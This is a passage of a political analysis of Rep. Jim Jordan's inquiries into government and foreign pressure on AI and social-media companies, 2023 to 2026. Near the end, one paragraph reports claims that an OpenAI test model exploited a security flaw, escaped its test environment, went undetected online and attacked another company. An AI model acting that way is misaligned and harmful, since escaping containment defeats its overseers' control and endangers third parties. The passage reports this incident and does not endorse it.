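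Most of the evidence was in public documents: the executive order, agency guidance, grant records and foreign laws. They show that the administration wanted developers to reduce what it called harmful bias. None of them contains an instruction to change a chatbot's answer on a political subject, or a developer's admission that it had done so. In the social media investigation, Jordan had internal messages in which Amazon and Facebook employees discussed pressure from the White House. He had no comparable evidence on AI, and the letters he sent the following spring were partly an attempt to find some.

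### The letters of March 2025

On 13 March 2025 Jordan wrote to Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These were the same sixteen companies that had signed the voluntary safety commitments the Biden White House collected from July 2023. Some reporters noticed that Elon Musk's company, xAI, was missing, at a time when Musk was working for Trump. xAI had not signed the commitments, which could innocently explain its omission, although it was also building a chatbot while Biden was in office.

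The letters were requests for voluntary cooperation, though some outlets called them subpoenas. The confusion may have arisen because Jordan had subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier over its content moderation.

The letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is typical. Jordan asked for the company's communications with the executive branch about moderating, restricting or suppressing content, which he defined to include an AI model's inputs and outputs. The request covered January 2020 to January 2025, with a deadline of 27 March. More than half of that period came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its best-known product, in November 2022. The start date makes more sense for an inquiry into social media and COVID-19. The end date coincides with the end of Biden's term.

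Jordan identified several ways the administration might have influenced the output of OpenAI's models. One was the voluntary commitments, in which companies promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. They also promised research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", which concerned Jordan most.

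Another was Executive Order 14110, a binding order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also directed agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms and the Commerce Department to write guidance on testing. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so it was no longer in force when Jordan was investigating it in March 2025.

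Jordan also cited the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release to test them and suggest improvements. Jordan saw this as a possible way to censor AI, because officials could ask for changes before a model's release without the public finding out.

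Neither the committee nor the sixteen companies seem to have published the replies or any account of what the companies handed over. Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025. The public evidence for the claim that the Biden administration censored chatbots is about the same as it was in December 2024. Officials could have done this, but no case has been documented.

### Bias rules and weapons tests

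Jordan's letters group very different activities under one heading, which weakens his argument. "Harmful bias" is the part of Biden's policy most open to his objection. What counts as bias in an answer about immigration or policing is a political question, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has a reason to adopt the government's view of it.

Much of the executive order's language on discrimination concerned software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. If a program rejects applicants because of their race, existing civil rights law applies, and telling the company to fix it doesn't suppress anyone's opinion. A rule about how a chatbot discusses race, however, could suppress opinions.

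Testing for weapons risks is even further from political speech. The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Their published results covered biology, hacking, and the models' ability to write software and do AI research. The institutes also tried to get around Claude's safeguards. A model that refuses to help someone cultivate a pathogen is, strictly speaking, withholding speech, and Jordan's wording was broad enough to cover an official's request for such a refusal. But that refusal has little to do with whether the model will discuss the origin of COVID-19 or write a poem about a Republican.

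Jordan did not draw these distinctions, though Biden's officials had made them easy to miss. The subjects for testing in the voluntary commitments included biological and chemical risks, hacking, and bias and discrimination. The executive order's definition of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, included searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". A reader could reasonably ask whether tests presented as security measures might also cover political opinions, though the published tests suggest they did not.

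The Trump administration's own changes suggest that the government can test AI for safety without censoring speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained, much as Jordan had, of censorship under the guise of national security. But the center kept the job of making voluntary testing agreements with developers, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk.

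### The case for worrying about pressure on chatbots

The underlying concern still has merit. Someone whose post is removed by a platform usually finds out and can complain, but a user who gets an evasive answer from a chatbot cannot tell whether anyone in government wanted the model trained to give it. One change in training also affects every conversation on the subject. Informal pressure on AI developers could therefore have more effect than pressure on platforms and leave less evidence, which is a good reason for Congress to ask for the correspondence.

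There is also some reason to doubt that the commitments were fully voluntary. When the White House announced the first ones in July 2023, it also said it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. A company might have signed because it agreed, and several were already doing much of what they promised, but it also knew that the people asking would soon be writing the rules.

The law supports Jordan's position up to a point. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (May 2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. To prove a violation involving AI, someone would have to show that officials made a threat, express or implied, connected to what a model would say, and a general pledge to research bias falls well short of that.

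### Pressure from Republican officials

At the 2024 hearing, Lukianoff told Jordan that Democrats would immediately understand the problem if a Republican administration tried the same thing. An opportunity to test that prediction came within eighteen months.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order does not regulate the versions sold to the public or threaten developers with prosecution, and its defenders can say that the government may choose what it buys. But federal contracts are valuable, and a developer may find it simpler to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. Jordan's staff had warned about this kind of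 leverage in December 2024.

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, went further the same month. After a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism, Bailey wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI demanding records about how they trained their models. He suggested the answers might break the state's consumer protection law and that the companies might not deserve their legal immunity for online content. Bailey's office was then pursuing *Missouri v. Biden*, its lawsuit over similar White House pressure on social media platforms. His letters are a clearer case of an official threatening a company over a chatbot's political opinion than anything in *Censorship's Next Frontier*.

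The companies were already moving in the direction Republicans wanted. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its published rules for ChatGPT to put more weight on discussing controversial subjects and presenting several points of view. It denied that it was trying to please the new administration, and it may simply have thought the old rules were too restrictive. To find out, the committee would have to ask for the company's communications with Trump's officials as well as Biden's, but Jordan's request to OpenAI only covered the period up to January 2025.

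## Foreign speech laws, federal AI legislation and the party leadership, 2025 to 2026

On 26 February 2025, shortly before his March letters to the AI companies, Jordan subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X for their communications with foreign governments about restrictions on speech. By then, the Biden officials he accused of informally pressuring companies had left office, and any new pressure from the White House would come from his own party, but foreign governments were still regulating the same companies. He subpoenaed Reddit in April and OpenAI in November.

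Some of the companies probably welcomed the subpoenas, because a company that wanted Jordan to see its files could now tell a European regulator that it had no choice. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025), the companies needed subpoenas to hand over documents "without interference by foreign governments". The announcement also quoted Meta's recent call for American help in resisting foreign censorship.

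Trump's return doesn't fully explain the shift, because Jordan's staff had already published two reports on Brazilian court orders in the spring of 2024. They date the European inquiry to that August, when Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for digital rules, wrote to Elon Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Breton warned about "spillovers" of American content into Europe and said he would make full use of his legal "toolbox". The Commission said he had acted without approval, and he resigned in September.

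### How a European law could affect an American's post

Breton's "toolbox" was the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU passed in 2022. It requires the largest online services to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including illegal content and harm to elections or public debate. Some of those risks involve legal speech, such as disinformation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to six percent of its global revenue for breaking the law.

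Jordan set out his theory in a cover letter to X that the House Judiciary Committee (2025) published. A platform threatened with a large fine under a foreign law tightens its rules to avoid it. Because most platforms use one set of rules everywhere, the tighter rules also apply to an American writing for other Americans, even if no foreign official asks for the post to come down. Jordan wrote that the strictest law could therefore set "de facto global censorship standards".

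The theory is plausible, but it gives Jordan a weaker legal argument than he had against the Biden administration. The First Amendment does not bind the European Commission, although his staff wrote as if it did, and Congress cannot repeal a European law. One remedy his staff cited was the No Censors on our Shores Act, a bill to deny entry to foreign officials who censor Americans.

### The July 2025 report

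The House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), its first interim staff report on the EU's Digital Services Act, on 25 July. The report describes an exercise from a closed workshop that the European Commission held for platforms that May. Jordan's staff wrote that the Commission had labeled a hypothetical post saying "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

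The staff left out most of the exercise. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that the imaginary user had also posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly sent harassing messages to a 16-year-old girl. The omission was seriously misleading. The staff do have a smaller point, because the workshop material treated the phrase as "coded language", and many people use it to mean only winning an election.

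The report also described requests from individual European countries. A Polish research institute flagged a TikTok post saying that electric cars were neither ecological nor economical. TikTok found no violation and left it up. By the Democrats' count, only one post among the report's examples seemed to have been removed, in a German case about deporting Syrians. The examples show that European authorities sometimes object to ordinary political opinions, but are poor evidence that platforms comply with their requests.

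The Democrats also cited Commission figures showing that official orders account for less than 0.001 percent of removals, while platforms make more than 99 percent of moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms of service. The figures are good evidence against the claim that European officials are deleting posts in large numbers, but they don't address Jordan's main theory, that the law changes the terms themselves. To support it, he needed evidence that a company had rewritten its worldwide rules because of the DSA.

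### TikTok's worldwide rules

*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), which Jordan's House Judiciary Committee published on 3 February, quotes an internal TikTok document about a revision of the company's Community Guidelines that began in 2023. The guidelines apply to everyone who uses TikTok. According to the document, the "primary motivation" for the changes was "to achieve compliance with the Digital Services Act". A summary from March 2024 also described the updates as "mainly related to compliance" with the law.

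The new rules kept "marginalizing speech" out of the For You feed, the main page where users discover videos. The term included "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment". Other rules covered "media presented out of context" and misinformation that "undermines public trust". A moderator could easily apply such vague wording to a true statement or a normal political argument.

This is the best evidence in either report, because TikTok's own staff attributed a worldwide change to a European law. But keeping a video out of the feed reduces its audience without deleting it. In describing the revision, Jordan's staff do not estimate how many American posts it affected or quote a Commission request for these rules. TikTok may have gone further than the law required out of caution, since the possible fine is six percent of revenue.

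The same day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the report "pure nonsense" and "completely unfounded," according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU rejects 'nonsense' censorship charge from Trump allies* (2026). He later said that Meta had made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and had reversed almost 30 percent of them, according to *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections* (Thomas, 2026). He credited the reversals to the DSA. If he is right, the law also helps people whose posts a platform has wrongly removed, though that does not account for TikTok's document.

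Claes de Vreese, a University of Amsterdam professor whom Thomas interviewed, said platforms had chosen to apply European rules worldwide and "could offer different services and requirements". The committee's Democrats had made the same point in 2025. Jordan's staff replied that separate rules would be expensive, would require platforms to know where each user was, and would be easy to evade with software that disguises a user's location.

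De Vreese is right that companies have a choice, and platforms already hide some posts only in the countries where they are illegal. But a law can influence that choice by making one option much cheaper, and the Commission's workshop had listed "continuous review of community guidelines" among its best practices. The TikTok documents support the claim that the DSA affected what Americans could easily see on one large platform, but not the report's broader claim that it "forced the world's largest social media platforms" to censor conservatives. The staff say only that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, "may have" changed its terms.

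Jordan's staff also found signs that Commission officials took a direct interest in American speech. In December 2022, before the DSA applied, officials asked platforms about an American documentary on vaccines, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film. In May 2024 TikTok asked whether a meeting with Věra Jourová, a Commission vice president, would also cover preparations for the US election, and the Commission said it would. The emails justify asking what Jourová wanted, but the agenda item alone doesn't show that she demanded the removal of any content.

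The staff's treatment of X is less persuasive. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, and the report called this a pretext for punishing X's defense of free speech. The Commission cited a misleading system of blue checkmarks, poor transparency about advertising, and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not a failure to take down posts.

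### Pressure on the regulators

Jordan presented the February report to journalists as a continuation of his case against the Biden White House. He said European officials "have no authority over Americans", according to The European Conservative's *Congressman Jim Jordan Warns EU Censorship Threatens Free Speech Beyond Europe* (2026). He also defended the decision to black out the names of company employees in the published documents but not those of Commission officials, saying the committee had a duty to protect personal data.

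His critics thought he was applying pressure too. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, linked the report to recent US travel bans on a former EU regulator and on campaigners, and called them part of a threat to democratic government in Europe. In *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction*, written after the 2025 report, the American advocacy group Public Knowledge accused Congress of ignoring more serious threats to speech at home.

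Prabhat Agarwal, who leads the Commission's DSA enforcement team, reportedly told other European officials that colleagues had moved from email to an encrypted app and often set messages to delete automatically. On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies about this. In his letter to TikTok, which the House Judiciary Committee (2026) published, he reminded the company that its subpoena was "continuing in nature" and required it to preserve such messages.

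The recipients included OpenAI and xAI, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Jordan had left xAI off his list of AI companies a year earlier, and it was probably included this time only because it had bought X in March 2025. The ten recipients were the same companies he had subpoenaed, with xAI in place of X.

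The inquiry also extended beyond Europe. In April 2026 Jordan's staff published a third report on Brazil, described in the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Reveals the Extent of the Brazilian Censorship Regime's Threat* (2026). The staff alleged that Brazilian authorities were targeting speech inside the United States and that American platforms had to comply or stop operating in Brazil.

### The OpenAI subpoena and ChatGPT's legal status

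Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI on 5 November 2025 for its communications with foreign governments about content moderation. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that he was worried about rules in the EU, the UK and Brazil. His letter to Sam Altman relied on ChatGPT being a "very large online platform" under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the summary in MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025).

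ChatGPT did not have that status. The DSA's strictest duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, which it can do once the service reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million. The Commission was then still assessing whether the service counted as a search engine, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains. This was difficult to decide because ChatGPT composes an answer, whereas a conventional search engine returns a list of links. In February 2026 the commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she hoped to settle the question by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026).

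On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the law, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). By then OpenAI was declaring 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The company has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

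So the letter, as MLex summarized it, was wrong about ChatGPT's status in November 2025 and about the category it would eventually fall into. The mistake about the category matters little, because very large platforms and search engines have the same duty to assess and reduce risks. The mistake about its status matters more, because Jordan wrote as if OpenAI already had an obligation that it did not yet have. That didn't invalidate the subpoena, since the committee's authority to investigate doesn't depend on European law. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to talk to the Commission while the decision was pending.

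Nobody yet knows whether Jordan's theory holds for chatbots. OpenAI could comply by training its model differently, which would change the answers Americans get, or by filtering answers only in Europe, which would not. The summary of the February 2026 report takes its examples from social media and contains nothing from OpenAI's files. The closest the report comes to AI is a set of questions the Commission sent TikTok in March 2024 about AI-generated posts. TikTok answered that it planned to use automated systems to moderate these posts on a large scale and to demote those it considered potentially misleading. This is ordinary content moderation applied to posts people made with AI.

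### The national AI framework

Jordan objected to foreign rules, and he also supported replacing state rules with a federal AI law. On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration released a framework for federal AI legislation, and Jordan welcomed it in a joint statement with Speaker Mike Johnson, Steve Scalise, and the chairs of the Energy and Commerce and Science committees (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). The five men promised to work with Democrats on a law that would give companies certainty, protect consumers and children, and help the country "beat China in the global AI race", but they did not mention censorship.

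The framework itself proposed banning government intervention in AI content and having federal law preempt, or override, state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). It also opposed creating a new federal agency to write AI rules, which matched the advice of Jordan's staff in 2024.

The framework's position on lawsuits fits Jordan's record less well. It appeared to tell states not to hold developers responsible when other people use their products unlawfully. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) compared this to Section 230, the legal shield that Jordan had wanted to narrow for online platforms. Section 230 concerns users' posts rather than what people do with a tool, but a broad shield for AI developers would still leave people with fewer ways to challenge an AI company in court.

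The Judiciary Committee has a claim to parts of any such bill because it handles civil liberties, the courts and copyright. Its subcommittee on AI had already held a hearing on state laws on 18 September 2025, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Darrell Issa, who chaired it, said the country could not develop the next generation of AI under "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", according to Bloomberg Government's *'Californication' of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025). An attempt in Congress to halt state regulation had failed that summer.

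The most developed House proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also make developers of the most advanced models publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. A narrower bill drawn from the same draft followed in July, with audits and transparency reports for those developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September no AI bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

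### Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act

Harriet Hageman, who had served on Jordan's Weaponization Subcommittee, separately took up the framework's speech proposals in her Preventing AI Censorship Act, introduced on 11 June 2026. The bill would let Americans sue federal employees who press an AI company to change its model's answers because of the viewpoint those answers express. It would also cover pressure to alter training data, to deny someone access because of their politics, or to disclose users' prompts so that officials could monitor lawful speech. It is unclear whether Jordan backed the bill. Her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), names no cosponsors and does not mention him.

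The bill would go well beyond the Supreme Court's rule against coercion, because it also covers an official who merely "encourages" a company to suppress a viewpoint. It would cover much of the conduct Jordan complained about under Biden without requiring proof of a threat. The announcement cites Trump's order against "woke AI" with approval, but an official in his administration who told a developer to remove a diversity viewpoint from its model could also violate the bill. The bill covers only federal employees, so it would not affect state attorneys general or European regulators.

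### AI safety and catastrophic risk

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to Johnson asking for immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They said an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown security flaw, reportedly escaped its test environment and gone undetected on the internet for days before attacking another company. Anthropic's models had been involved in three incidents, which the company did not detect for months.

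The letter was addressed to Johnson but included a request that he work with the relevant committees. Johnson said in September that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies "can self-regulate", Roll Call reported. Trump called the issue a "hoax".

Jordan has made no known public statement about these incidents or about catastrophic risk from AI more generally, so his views on the subject are unknown. Johnson's and Trump's remarks are not evidence of Jordan's views, and neither is his opposition to content rules, since a person can object to political pressure on chatbots and still want developers to prevent their models from hacking people.

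### From committee chair to minority leader

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Johnson decided not to run for House minority leader. Jordan announced his candidacy in a letter to colleagues the day after the election. He told them that "offense, not defense, wins elections" and called himself "battle-tested on the oversight front", according to Greene. He also warned that Democrats would investigate the administration and "private entities across the country". He had himself been investigating technology companies for almost four years. He beat Scalise in a secret ballot on 10 November. Colleagues called him a "fighter" who could take on the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, according to CBS News' *With Jim Jordan as leader, House Republicans signal they're ready to fight* (2026).

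The new job gives him more influence over his party and much less over companies. A minority leader directs the party's strategy on the House floor, helps assign its members to committees, and negotiates for it. He cannot schedule a vote, call a committee hearing or issue a subpoena. Democrats will chair the Judiciary Committee and will not need Jordan's agreement to hold the AI hearings that Casar and colleagues requested.

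House subpoenas also expire with the Congress that issued them. Jordan's demand for OpenAI's communications will lapse on 3 January 2027, a few days after the company's deadline for complying with the DSA, so he will have almost no time to use the subpoena to find out how the law affects ChatGPT.

Jordan will keep some power over legislation if his members stay united and Trump sides with them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 146 House members can block an override if everyone votes, fewer than the 179 who voted in the leadership ballot. If Democrats pass an AI bill that Trump vetoes, Jordan's party can sustain the veto, but a bill with Trump's support could pass without Jordan's. The passages of Jordan's letter that Greene quotes do not mention AI, and he has made no known statement on the subject since the vote.
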